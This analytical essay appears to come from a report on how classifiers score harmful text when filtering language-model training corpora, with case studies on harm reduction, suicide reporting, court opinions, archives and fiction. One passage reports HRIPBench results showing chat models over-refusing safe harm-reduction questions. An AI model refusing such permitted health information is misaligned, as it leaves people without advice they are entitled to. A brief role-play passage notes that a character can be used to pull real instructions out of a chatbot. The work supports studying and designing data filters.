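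The service also flagged only 1.3% of harmless English texts that resembled harmful ones, and none of the educational texts. Those texts covered education in general, so they are indirect evidence about clinical pages. The service flagged 4.3% of harmless texts originally written in Ukrainian, and every flagged text was a minimal-edit contrast, meaning it differed from a harmful text by a few words. Recovery posts can be that similar to pro-disorder posts. However, the test texts were synthetic, and *SITO* warns that results can depend on which model wrote them. *CuratorKIT*'s advice to raise the threshold for clinical text is still the more practical warning for developers.

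### Harm reduction as a stance of its own

Harm reduction is a public health approach that tries to limit the damage from drug use without requiring people to stop. IAPAC's *WHAT IS HARM REDUCTION?*, from an association of HIV care providers, calls for "non-judgmental, non-coercive" services and doesn't make an end to all drug use the measure of success. National Harm Reduction Coalition's *Harm Reduction Issues* puts it this way: "using drugs introduces risk – but there are ways to make it safer." (Papers on corpus filtering, including Stranisci and Hardmeier's, also use "harm reduction" for removing harmful text, which in practice may mean removing this advice.)

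Such text does not fit well on a scale from "against" to "for", because it expresses one attitude to drug use and another to the damage drug use causes. The table shows the two attitudes separately for four invented examples. Naloxone is a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses.

| Text | Drug use | Overdose | Practical detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drugs ruin lives. Never start." | Against | Against | None |
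| "Don't use alone, and keep naloxone within reach." | Neutral | Against | How to survive |
| "New stock, discreet delivery, message for prices." | For | Silent | How to buy |
| "Only cowards worry about how much they take." | For | Dismissive | None |

Averaging the two attitudes in the second row would put the leaflet near a neutral news report, although it has a definite aim and gives direct advice. Its practical detail counts as instruction if the harm is drug use, because it makes drug use safer, but if the harm is overdose, the same detail helps prevent it. Annotators therefore need to know which harm they are labelling before they use the instruction label.

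Current schemes don't settle how to score harm-reduction text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* counts "addiction rehabilitation resources" as topical and "instructional content for substance abuse" as toxic, and a harm-reduction leaflet on drug use could fit either category. The rubric of Maini and colleagues gives detailed references to illegal activities at least a 4 out of 5, which would put the leaflet on the same level as encouragement of violence.

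A critic of harm reduction might object that safer-use advice could make drug use more attractive, and that a neutral tone could suggest approval. Public health researchers have looked for the first effect in needle exchanges. A 2004 review for the World Health Organization by Alex Wodak and Annie Cooney found no persuasive evidence that the exchanges lead people to start injecting or to inject more often. The review covered a service rather than written advice, so it doesn't settle the question for leaflets, but it weakens the assumption that making drug use safer increases it. A stronger objection is that writers can disguise instructions as safety advice. A "safety guide" to making drugs at home also teaches people to make them. A scoring policy could keep advice on surviving drug use and remove advice on production or sale.

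*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 11 language models give harm-reduction advice. These were chat models, not document harm scorers, but their errors show whether such models tend to be too cautious or too permissive on the subject. The benchmark has 2,160 questions with answers from harm-reduction sources, including 1,638 yes-or-no questions about whether something is safe. GPT-4.1 answered 88.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, with 96.4% precision and 78.0% recall. If "yes" is the positive answer, these figures imply that it said "no" to 22% of the things the sources consider safe and "yes" to fewer than 3% of those they consider unsafe. OpenBio-70B, a medical model, answered "no" to nearly everything and was right 59.0% of the time.

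Wang and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards are partly responsible, and they cite concerns that these reflect a prohibitionist view of drugs. Missing knowledge probably contributes too, since GPT-4.1's recall rose to 88.4% when the researchers gave it relevant passages from the sources. The benchmark treats the sources as correct and relies on yes-or-no answers that GPT-4o-mini extracted from them, so some of the disagreements may be errors in the benchmark.

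The models often overestimated the risk of combining drugs, but they still made dangerous mistakes. For example, o4-mini described opioids with ketamine as low-risk under medical supervision, two levels below the source's rating of "Dangerous". A scorer built on a model that makes similar errors might flag a sound leaflet for mentioning the combination and miss a page that wrongly calls it safe.

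### When a report harms its readers

So far, the cases favour keeping text that depicts or discusses a harm without endorsing it. Research on suicide reporting is the strongest evidence against making that a general rule. In 1974, the sociologist David Phillips compared US suicide figures after front-page stories about suicides with the figures expected for the same months. Suicides rose after 26 of 33 stories and fell after seven, although the newspapers hadn't recommended suicide. Phillips called this the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel, which contemporaries blamed for imitative suicides.

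A 2020 review in the *BMJ* by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues narrowed the finding by combining studies from several countries. Suicides rose by about 13% after reports of a celebrity's suicide, and suicides by the same method rose by about 30% when the reports named it. General reporting on suicide had no clear association with the number of deaths. The studies were observational, so other events may explain some of the increase, but the larger rise in suicides by the reported method is hard to explain without imitation.

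Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that Austrian newspaper articles from 2005 about people who considered suicide but didn't attempt it were followed by fewer suicides. They named this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself. Randomised trials have since found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduce suicidal thoughts in vulnerable readers.

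Media guidelines build on both effects. The World Health Organization asks journalists to leave out the method and place, avoid repeating or sensationalising the story, and say where to find help. In Vienna, suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of 1987, after newspapers adopted such guidelines. The guidelines still allow newspapers to cover suicide. A filter that removed every page on the subject would remove stories of people coping with suicidal crises along with those that risk prompting imitation.

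The finding doesn't apply directly to a training corpus. It concerns people who may already be at risk, who read about somebody they identify with and may imitate that person. A model can't end its own life, and nobody at risk reads the corpus, so the higher death rate after a news report is not evidence that training on the report makes a model more harmful.

Suicide reports in training data could harm vulnerable readers through what the model later writes. A model trained on thousands of reports that name the method and the place may name them too when a distressed user asks about a death in the news. This is a hypothesis about models, so the newspaper studies can't test it. Researchers could train one model on reports that follow the guidelines and another on reports of the same deaths that break them, then have clinicians rate both models' answers to users in distress. Developers can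 also influence the answers after pretraining. In the 35 sessions that Ash's classifier missed but clinicians confirmed as suicidal, the chatbot still gave the user the number of the US crisis line.

Method details count as instruction whatever the reporter's attitude. A developer who wants to follow the guidelines could mask the sentences that describe the method and keep the rest of the report, including the information on where to find help.

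## News, court records, historical documents and evidence of atrocities

Courts, archives and newsrooms often have to repeat harmful words exactly, so their pages can share a lot of wording with propaganda. Journalists can report a suicide accurately without giving the method, but a judge in an incitement case has less freedom to leave out the words at issue, because they are the offence. An archivist who cut the racist passages from a scanned newspaper would no longer have a faithful copy.

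### The author's stance and the archive's stance

Three of the village documents contain the pamphlet's sentence for different reasons. The reporter quotes it to help explain a fire, though she could have paraphrased it. The judge reproduces it for the record, so that anyone can check whether it incites. The historian reprints the pamphlet as evidence of what people wrote, though its author did want the expulsion. Most of the words in the news report and the judgment come from people who don't share the pamphleteer's view, but nearly all the words in the reprint are the pamphleteer's. Because the pamphleteer and the historian have different stances, the designers of a scorer have to decide which one the score should reflect.

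This invented notice is in the style of American newspapers of the 1850s: "For sale at the courthouse on Monday, a carpenter aged 30 and his wife, a good cook, with or without their two children." The seller endorses the harm by presenting the sale of people as ordinary business, and he uses the notice to carry it out. A library that scans the newspaper keeps the notice as evidence of slavery. Most scorers would pass the notice because it contains no hostile words, whether their designers meant to judge the seller's stance or the library's.

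The library's stance can affect a model only if the text expresses it, and the scanned page usually doesn't include the library's catalogue entry. The page then shows only the seller's stance, so the correct label is endorsement. The developer can still keep the page, and adding a line with the newspaper's name and date would show what it is without changing the notice. If developers deleted all such notices, a model could still learn about the trade from historians, but its training data would lack the sellers' matter-of-fact tone, which is part of the evidence.

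An annotated edition of propaganda contains both the propagandist's stance and the editors'. In 2016, the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published an edition of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with more than 3,500 notes that correct and explain it. A single label for the whole book would be wrong about either Hitler's text or the notes. A developer could use the editors' stance to decide whether to keep the book, and Hitler's to decide how to treat his passages. If the developer masked those passages, the model would learn to write the notes but not his sentences. Masking works here only if each note stays next to the passage it discusses, but the edition prints its notes around the original text, and a text-extraction program could move them to the end of the chapter.

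### Old newspapers and modern classifiers

Scorers also make errors on old text because its language is unfamiliar. *Toxicity of the Commons* deals with Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain text, mostly from books and periodicals of the 18th and 19th centuries. Much of it comes from scans, and the software that turned the page images into text left many errors. The researchers behind *Toxicity of the Commons* ran a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, trained on modern web text, on a sample. They didn't consider many of the highest-scoring texts toxic. These included:

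- a newspaper report of a man who attacked his mother with a razor (0.99);
- a passage of biblical law about tithes and forbidden food (0.99);
- a French text about inscriptions on church bells, full of capital letters and scanning errors (0.97);
- a newspaper page with remarks on discipline, an advertisement for baking powder and an article about the census.

The researchers suspect that the classifier reacted to words such as "fear" and "army", to archaic language and to capital letters. Only the text about the razor attack has much to do with harm, and it is an ordinary crime report. Word lists have a similar problem. In one collection of historical newspapers, the word "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal, so a blocklist containing it would have removed harmless pages. The researchers give examples but no removal rate, so their test doesn't measure how often these filters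 fail on old text. They warn that errors do more damage here because there is much less digitised historical text than web text.

They therefore built their own classifier, Celadon, which rates a passage from 0 to 3 on five dimensions of harm: violence and four kinds of bias (race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability). The scale measures stance more than topic. A passage scores 0 if it mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, 1 if it only implies a bias, 2 if it expresses one clearly but without aggression, and 3 if it promotes hatred, calls for violence or argues persuasively for a stereotype. To make the training data, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B label two million passages, using a prompt they had refined against 15 human-labelled passages. On passages not used in training, Celadon matched Llama's labels with an accuracy of 70% to 75%, depending on the dimension,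 weighted to allow for the rarity of high scores.

The labels still sometimes reflect a passage's topic. Llama was very sensitive to any description of a violent event, so the violence scores partly measure whether a text depicts violence. Some human labels don't fit the scale either. One passage criticises white people in the American South who refuse to do manual labour and leave it to Black people. The annotators gave it 2 for racial bias, although they noted that it describes the situation objectively and seems critical of it. They gave a report of a fight in a grocery shop 0 for bias about origin, although they noted that it described the Native Americans involved in a derogatory way. With only 15 passages to guide the prompt, a few such inconsistencies could affect many of Llama's labels.

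The researchers add up a text's five scores to decide what to do with it. A total of up to 3 counts as harmless, unless it comes from a 3 on one dimension. In that case, or if the total is 4 to 6, the text gets a content warning. Texts that total 7 or more are rewritten. Each dimension contributes at most 3, so a text must score on at least three dimensions to reach 7. The village pamphlet, with 3 for origin and 3 for violence, would stay in the corpus with a warning. A travel book with moderate prejudices about a people's origin, women, religion and disabilities could reach 8 and be sent for rewriting. The total therefore depends more on how many kinds of prejudice a text contains than on how strongly it promotes any of them. The system's leniency is partly deliberate, because the researchers wanted to preserve the historical character of the texts.

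The content warning adds the framing that an old source such as the slave-sale notice lacks. Llama writes the warning in the source's language, with either cultural, ethical, legal or moral reasons why the text may be harmful or a statement that it is not harmful. The source stays intact. But the warning depends on a small model's understanding of history, and a wrong explanation could mislead the model trained on it.

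*Common Corpus* (2025), a later report on the collection, says that the Celadon classifier may not work on web text without adaptation. A classifier that recognises old prejudice well can still be unsuitable for scoring a modern news site that quotes it.

### Three Supreme Court cases

Court opinions pose the problem even when they are written in modern language. For *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) collected about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text and ran four toxicity scorers on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. The table gives each scorer's rating, from 0 to 1, for one sentence from each of three cases.

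| Case and sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857): free descendants of enslaved Africans are not citizens | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967): description of a law that made interracial marriage a crime | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969): statement that a majority doesn't have to be shielded from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

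The *Dred Scott* opinion denied citizenship to Black Americans. *Loving* struck down a ban on interracial marriage, and a third opinion struck down a city's obstacle to fair-housing laws. All four scorers rated the sentence from *Loving* as more toxic than the one from *Dred Scott*.

Henderson and colleagues warn that filters could easily delete *Hunter* and *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*. On these figures, only ToxiGen would do this, and only with a threshold between 0.54 and 0.81. With a threshold of 0.5, profanity-check and Detoxify would flag only *Loving*. One sentence is weak evidence about a whole opinion, and *Dred Scott* contains cruder sentences than the one scored here. But a scorer can't be measuring stance if it gives a higher toxicity score to an opinion that describes a racist law than to one that upholds racism.

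Deleting *Loving* would be a clear error, but keeping *Dred Scott* would not in itself be a mistake. *Dred Scott* endorsed a harm, but it is a historical source, and without it the training data would cover the case only through other people's summaries. A developer trying to correct the scorers' ranking by lowering the threshold until *Dred Scott* failed would lose both opinions.

The same problem appears in the scores for civil rights cases as a group. The share of sentences scored as toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling legal segregation. Henderson and colleagues think that many of these opinions quoted racist laws before striking them down. Quotation can't be the whole explanation, because the *Hunter* sentence quotes no racist law and ToxiGen still scored it 0.81, probably because of its subject. Perspective scored about one sentence in 40 at 0.535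 or higher in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended official school segregation. A filter that removed any opinion with a sentence above 0.5 would remove *Brown*.

Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences with the highest ToxiGen scores, added two sentences of context before and after each, and scored the longer passages. The scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some of the fall may be a correct response to framing, such as a judge's remark that a law is invalid. But extra text can also lower a score by diluting a harmful sentence, and the researchers found plainly offensive passages whose scores fell.

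### What courts leave out

Henderson and colleagues suggest that developers learn from the rules judges follow for handling offensive words and private facts, which legislators and judges worked out in public over many years. Professional codes in the US, Canada and the UK forbid judges and lawyers to use overtly biased language themselves, but judges commonly quote in full the epithets that appear in the evidence. Some do so for accuracy and others to make readers understand what a victim heard, though some lawyers dispute that this is necessary.

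A developer who followed this norm would remove derogatory words that a writer uses and keep those that a writer quotes. Henderson and colleagues add a condition about length, because some models of the time could process only 512 tokens at once. If a quotation filled most of that space, the model would learn from it as if the author meant it. Models now train on much longer stretches of text, which makes the courts' norm easier to adopt, but a long quotation can still be far from the sentence that condemns it.

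Court privacy rules protect people while leaving an account of what happened. US federal courts keep dates of birth, account numbers, identity numbers and the names of minors out of public filings, even when a date of birth is already public. They generally allow people who say they were sexually assaulted to use pseudonyms. German courts omit all identifying information from published judgments. A developer could treat testimony about abuse the same way, masking the witness's name and birthplace and keeping the rest.

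A scorer might learn some of these distinctions from court decisions. Henderson and colleagues trained a small model on decisions by the US Board of Immigration Appeals, which names some applicants and gives only initials for others. The model predicted from single paragraphs which cases used initials, with an F1 of about 0.80. They then added a sentence to unrelated biographies. A statement that the person was seeking asylum or had suffered torture made the model more likely to recommend a pseudonym, and a statement about a criminal offence made it less likely, which fits the federal rules on disclosure. This work concerned privacy, and nobody has shown that a similar method would teach a model when a slur is necessary evidence.

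The US House of Representatives can also keep offensive, or "unparliamentary", words in its record, and removing them requires the House's permission or order. Corpus developers rarely record what they remove. They could at least list the legal documents that a filter removed, so that a lawyer could notice that *Brown* was among them.

### The Duluth postcard

Rewriting changes a record even more than redaction does. Maini and colleagues turned an archive page on the Duluth lynchings, a record of the same kind as the slave-sale notice and the annotated edition, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The people who made and bought the postcard treated a murder as a souvenir. The archive's caption describes it neutrally, and the parent in the rewritten version condemns the crime.

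Most of the short caption is evidence. It gives the place and the year, says that all three victims were Black, describes their positions in the photograph, and says that postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the US. In the opening of the rewritten version that Maini and colleagues print, the child has seen a postcard of "some people hanging from trees", and the parent explains that people did "very hurtful things" because of racism and a lack of understanding. The new text keeps the postcard, the hanging and racism as a cause, but omits the town, the year, the number of victims and the souvenir trade.

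The souvenir trade is the most important detail for understanding the picture, because people who bought and posted such cards were proud of the killings or at least comfortable with them. The phrase "a lack of understanding" doesn't convey that. The rewriting also wrongly adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention. The mob in Duluth hanged Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie from a light pole in the street. Llama apparently added the trees because they are part of the usual image of a lynching. A model trained on many rewritten pages could learn the typical version of an atrocity instead of what happened.

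The instructions are probably part of the cause. Maini and colleagues wanted to preserve essential facts, but they also wanted every sentence to be safe when read alone, which is hard to achieve in a sentence that says how the victims' bodies lay. They also asked for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and dates and numbers fit poorly in some of them, such as a conversation with a young child.

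One argument for their method is that a model can still learn the facts from other pages about Duluth in the corpus. The conversation may also teach it to discuss racist violence with a child, which the caption can't do. Losing a page is more serious if it is the only record of an event, as a survivor's testimony may be. A developer could avoid the loss by keeping the original caption and adding the conversation after it. The model would then be trained on both the evidence and the explanation, but it would also learn to produce the caption.

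### Removed videos from Syria

Social media companies faced a similar choice with videos of war, and their experience shows that automated removal can take evidence offline. In 2017, YouTube announced that it would use machine learning to find and remove violent extremist content. Its rules made exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic material if the uploader supplied enough context. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, from September 2020, reports that the Syrian Archive, a project that collects footage of human rights violations, had preserved 1,748,358 YouTube videos by June 2020, of which 361,061 (21%) were no longer online.

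Users had deleted some of the missing videos themselves or made them private, so the 21% is not a rate of wrongful removal. Facebook's appeal figures give some idea of how often platforms make mistakes. In the first three months of 2020, users appealed the removal of 479,700 posts with graphic violence, and Facebook restored 119,500, about a quarter. Users probably appeal more often when a removal was wrong, so this share overestimates the error rate, but it also leaves out removals that nobody appealed.

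One cause of the errors was that filters treated identical copies the same way. Several companies share a database of hashes, digital fingerprints of files that one of them has classified as terrorist content, and can use it to block new uploads. An execution video has the same hash whether a member of the armed group or a lawyer uploads it. According to Human Rights Watch, even a small edit or added context lets a file past the filter, so a lawyer could get the video through by adding commentary, and the armed group could do so by making a small cut.

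Better classifiers would not fully solve the problem, because some of the most useful evidence comes from people who approved of the crimes. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, largely on the basis of seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. A documentary exception would not cover videos that perpetrators post to show off. In another case, described by Human Rights Watch, the US-led coalition in Iraq posted footage of an airstrike with a caption that falsely called the target a car-bomb factory. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi, saw the video and recognised his own house and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. Journalists had saved a copy of the video before the coalition took it down.

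Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should remove material that incites violence, but asks them to keep it in an archive that investigators can use. It cites American rules on child sexual exploitation, under which companies take the material down but preserve it for 90 days and send a copy to a national centre. Under this proposal, a platform could remove a video from public view because of the uploader's stance and still keep it for its value as evidence.

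The comparison with training data is limited, because removing a page from a corpus doesn't delete it from the web, and a prosecutor doesn't need a language model's memory of a video. But the proposal shows that developers can leave a document out of training and still preserve it. For the Portuguese and Hindi corpora, developers already keep the pages they filter out as a separate subset, where historians and researchers can check them.

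### Jersild v. Denmark

A moderator or scorer that exempts reporting needs a way to tell it from promotion. The European Court of Human Rights considered this distinction in *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994). In 1985, Jens Olaf Jersild, a journalist at the Danish national broadcaster, interviewed three members of a racist youth group called the Greenjackets. He cut more than five hours of interview to a few minutes for a Sunday news programme. The youths compared Black people to animals, insulted immigrants and described throwing paint into a family's home. A Copenhagen court convicted the youths for their remarks and Jersild for aiding and abetting them.

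The European Court found, by twelve votes to seven, that convicting Jersild had violated his freedom of expression. It considered how he had prepared the item, its content, the context of the broadcast and the purpose of the programme. An important factor was whether the item as a whole objectively appeared to have the purpose of spreading racist ideas, which the judges could assess without finding out what Jersild privately believed.

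Several features of the broadcast counted in his favour. The presenter introduced the item by referring to public debate about racism and asking who hated minorities. Jersild mentioned the youths' criminal records and contradicted some of their claims, for example by pointing out that many Black Americans have important jobs. The programme was serious and aimed at a well-informed audience. According to the Council of Europe's *Jersild v. Denmark*, the Court held that states should not punish journalists for helping to spread an interviewee's statements "unless there are particularly strong reasons for doing so". The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Journalistic coverage of racist statements protected by Article 10 ECHR* adds that the Court considered the conviction disproportionate to the aim of protecting other people's rights.

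In a joint dissent (available on Lexploria), several judges argued that Jersild's editing had probably kept the crudest remarks, so he had to add at least a clear statement of disapproval. They thought the majority had found disapproval in "cryptic remarks" that some viewers could miss. A model trained on the text can also miss such subtle disapproval. But a scorer that required explicit condemnation would flag a large share of ordinary news, since reporters usually leave the judgment to their readers. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were already reporting pages.

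The majority's criteria are more useful for a scorer because most of them concern things that can be visible on a page. A scorer could check whether the text attributes the offensive words to somebody, whether the writer or another speaker challenges them, and whether the surrounding material informs readers about the people who said them. The programme's audience and reputation are harder to infer, though the website's address may help. The Court also treated the speakers differently from the journalist, and had no doubt that the youths' own remarks were not protected as free expression. This distinction corresponds to labelling the quoted words and the document separately.

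The judgment is a useful test for such a rubric because the judges reproduced the transcript of the broadcast, including the slurs, and quoted the worst remarks again when they listed the charges. A blocklist containing those slurs would remove the judgment, while a scorer that applied the Court's criteria would keep it. The same scorer would flag a web page that copied only the youths' answers, without Jersild's questions, the presenter's introduction and the interview with the social worker.

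## Fiction and role-play

The Greenjackets had said what Jersild broadcast, so the judges could ask what he meant by repeating it. In the village novel, a character says "They should be driven out of the village" at an invented meeting. The novelist made up the line, so she isn't quoting anybody, and she isn't asserting it either. A scorer that sorts harmful sentences into those a writer means and those a writer quotes has no category for it.

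### Pretended assertion and truth in a story

John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) asks what novelists are doing when they write sentences that look like assertions. Searle compares a newspaper report with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a lieutenant potters in a garden near Dublin in April 1916. The reporter commits herself to the truth of what she writes, has to be able to give evidence for it, and is insincere if she doesn't believe it. None of this applies to Murdoch. Searle concludes that she is pretending to make assertions, without intending to deceive. Her words keep their ordinary meanings, but a convention she shares with her readers suspends the commitments.

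Not every sentence in a work of fiction has to be pretence. Searle takes the first line of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, as Tolstoy's own assertion. He determines what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Murdoch made no mistake if her lieutenant never existed, but Conan Doyle would have made one if he had sent Sherlock Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route. Fiction can also give real instructions, as the village novel does if it correctly describes where to find the valve behind the chapel.

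Searle also holds that nothing in the wording makes a text fiction, because that depends on the author's intention. In practice, the wording is still a good guide. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) reports classifiers that separated fiction from non-fiction with F1 scores between 0.886 and 0.998, depending on the collections. They relied heavily on features such as perception verbs and words for body parts. Even first-person fiction and memoirs were easy to tell apart (0.964). But a propagandist can copy these storytelling features, and they help less with unusual passages. *Toxicity of the Commons* calls its passage about the razor attack literary, although it reads like a newspaper's crime report.

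You can't tell what a text conveys about the real world just from knowing that it is fiction. In 1978, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that a statement is true in a story if it is true in the possible worlds most like ours where somebody tells the story as known fact. In a second version, he replaced our world with the world as the author's community believed it to be. On either version, it can be true in a novel that newcomer families poisoned the village well without being true anywhere else. But the novelist can invent the poisoning to make the families' expulsion look like self-defence, and readers may then think worse of real newcomers. If the author's community already believed that newcomers did such things, the families could be guilty in the story under Lewis's second version even if the novelist never says so.

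Readers accept time travel in a story, but many balk if the narrator says that a murder was right because of the victim's origin. Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that these readers suspect the author of wanting them to adopt the judgment outside the story as well. This gives a workable idea of endorsement in fiction, in which a story endorses a harm if it invites readers to approve of that harm in the real world. *Fictions that don't tell the truth* supports the distinction between pretence and harmlessness, since it concludes that fictional statements can mislead but never lie, and lists pernicious stereotypes among the things they can convey.

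### Character, narrator, work and author

Endorsement can appear at four levels, and it can be present at one of them without the others.

| Level | Endorsement in the village novel | Where readers find it |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "They should be driven out," says the miller. | In the line itself |
| Narrator | It was the first sensible thing anyone had said all evening. | In the narrator's comments |
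| Work as a whole | The families leave, the fever ends and the village dances. | In the plot, especially the ending |
| Author | The foreword hopes that other villages will find the same courage. | In forewords, interviews and other writings |

The critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" in 1961 for the author whom readers infer from a book, as distinct from the person who wrote it. A scorer usually has only the implied author to go on. The scorer should therefore treat fiction as endorsing a harm only if the work as a whole presents that harm as good, however vicious the plot requires its characters to be.

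In Edgar Allan Poe's *The Tell-Tale Heart* (1843), the narrator kills an old man and insists throughout that he is sane. No other character contradicts him, so readers judge him by the mismatch between his claims and his behaviour, and finally by his confession, which he makes because he thinks he can hear the dead man's heart. The opening lines already suggest that something is wrong with him, but a passage from the middle, in which he boasts of how patiently he opened the bedroom door each night, could pass for a real stalker's diary on its own.

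The 15 passages that annotators labelled by hand for *Toxicity of the Commons* include a similar extract, in which a narrator creeps through a house with a revolver and threatens a Black man he finds in the hall. The annotators scored the violence only 1 out of 3, partly because the narrator seemed to be a character readers shouldn't empathise with. They scored the racial bias 2, citing another speaker's insult and the narrator's own description of the man's face. But the extract appears to come from *A Costume Piece* (1899), one of E. W. Hornung's stories about the gentleman burglar Raffles, and its narrator is the hero's likeable accomplice. The low score for violence may still be right, since these are light adventure stories, but the annotators were guessing about the narrator and could have learned from the rest of the story that they were wrong.

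*The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, which Daniel Defoe published anonymously in 1702, is satire written in a bigot's voice. Defoe was a Dissenter, a Protestant outside the Church of England, but he wrote as a Church zealot who wanted the Dissenters wiped out. Some readers took the pamphlet seriously, and after his authorship came out he stood in the pillory. Readers recognise this kind of satire by noticing exaggeration and knowing who wrote it. Exaggeration is a weak sign when real zealots write almost as wildly, and the full text may not identify the author, while an extract is even less likely to.

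Modern audiences make the same mistake even with plenty of context. Heather LaMarre and colleagues found in 2009 that conservative viewers of *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a right-wing pundit, were more likely than liberal viewers to think that he only pretended to be joking. A developer who labels documents by their visible stance would have to label Defoe's pamphlet, without context, as endorsement. If an editor added a line identifying it as satire, the label would change and the pamphlet would be worth keeping.

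William Pierce, the leader of an American neo-Nazi group, published the recruiting novel *The Turner Diaries* under a pseudonym in 1978. It is written as the diary of a fighter in a race war. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, sold copies at gun shows. The foreword and epilogue are by a fictional historian of a later age. Frames like this often distance a book from its narrator, but Pierce's historian honours the diarist as a martyr. A scoring rule that treated any editorial frame as mitigating would therefore badly misjudge the book.

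Readers identify a recruiting novel by what the plot rewards, who gets to answer the hero and how the book ends. Searle says that almost any important work of fiction conveys a message that isn't in its text, and admits that there is no general theory of how authors do this. The most openly hateful pages of a recruiting novel would fail if scored on their own, as they should. A chapter in which the hero repairs a radio might look like part of any thriller, although it also helps to recruit readers.

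Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a militia captain addressing new recruits, and the role-play continues for forty messages. It has no narrator and may never reach an ending. Searle describes the text of a play as something like a recipe that tells actors what to pretend, but the participants in a role-play write and perform at the same time. The opening request, any stage directions, and the moments when a participant breaks character show that they are pretending. An extract from the twentieth message may contain none of these, only the captain's speech.

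The pretence may also cover only part of the conversation. If the user, still playing a recruit, asks how to cut off a family's water and the captain answers correctly, the answer is a real instruction. People can also use a character to talk about something they really intend. A scorer should therefore see the beginning of the conversation as well as the passage in question, and judge practical details as it would outside fiction.

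### How film and book classification handles the problem

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films by age and has to decide whether a film with a racist character is itself racist. According to its guide to discrimination, it considers when a work was made, whether a historical setting provides context, and the intent behind the language, behaviour or portrayal. A reclaimed term may be acceptable at a lower age rating. Earlier editions of its general guidelines allowed discriminatory language at 12A and 15 provided the work as a whole did not endorse it. They also considered tone, including how far a film made harmful behaviour seem normal. The current edition came into force on 1 May 2024, after a consultation with 12,000 people, according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you*.

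A 1993 New Zealand law, which covers books as well as films, draws a similar line. It bans publications that "promote or support" any of a short list of extreme harms, such as sexual exploitation of children and torture. When a publication only describes violence or cruelty, censors weigh the extent and manner of the description, the dominant effect of the whole work, its literary merit and its purpose.

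A rubric for training documents could copy several of these practices:

- judge the work's attitude to the harm separately from its characters' attitudes;
- look for criticism inside the story, such as the consequences of an act or another character's reply;
- take the date and historical setting into account;
- describe the content in a separate field, as the BBFC does with the content advice it gives alongside an age rating.

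The last of these would let a developer record "strong violence" for a war novel without implying that the novel approves of war. Wolska, Schröder and Potthast's group worked only on content labels.

*Trigger Warnings* (2022) trained classifiers to predict whether writers on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own had put a violence warning on a story, with F1 scores from 0.585 to 0.798. Qiao and Pope (2022), in *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, tried to predict age ratings and got poor accuracy with several classes and better accuracy with two. They also found some evidence that writers rate their own stories wrongly, which would make the sites' labels noisy. The labels also don't record a story's attitude to the harm it depicts.

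Other parts of film classification are harder to copy. Examiners watch the whole film and can hear how an actor delivers a line. Their ratings also serve a different purpose, since an 18 certificate means a film is for adults, not that it endorses anything.

### What scorers do with stories

The largest count comes from chatbot conversations. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection. A language model identified 195,271 of them (34%) as requests for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. WildChat's creators had already labelled a conversation toxic if OpenAI's moderation service or Detoxify, an open classifier, flagged any turn in it. They labelled 35% of the fiction conversations toxic and, by subtraction, about 7% of the others. Fiction therefore makes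 up 71% of the flagged conversations.

These figures don't show how often the scorers were wrong. The language model judged 27% of the fiction to be sexually explicit, and a scorer designed to detect sexual content should flag it. At least 15,513 flagged conversations were fiction that the model did not label explicit, but some may contain violence or hate, and others may be explicit, because the model missed about three in ten explicit conversations in a hand-labelled sample. The 35% also largely reflects the tastes of a small share of users, since 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

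Whether a flag on fiction is an error depends on the policy. *Clio* (2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for grouping user conversations, reports that the company's safety classifiers flagged 60% of a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a group of unconstrained role-plays on sensitive themes. The paper lists both groups under possible false negatives, because the classifiers flagged less than the researchers expected. A developer who wanted to keep fiction that doesn't endorse harm might check the same flags for false positives.

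Individual examples show how vocabulary can decide the score. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* includes a model-written narrative passage in which a character laughs and says, using three swear words, that this isn't live television but a murder.

Detoxify scored the passage 0.9956 out of 1. The 2026 paper treats the passage as toxic and notes that the classifier gives a wide range of texts nearly the same score near the top of its scale, so a developer couldn't use Detoxify's highest scores to distinguish a thriller from a real threat.

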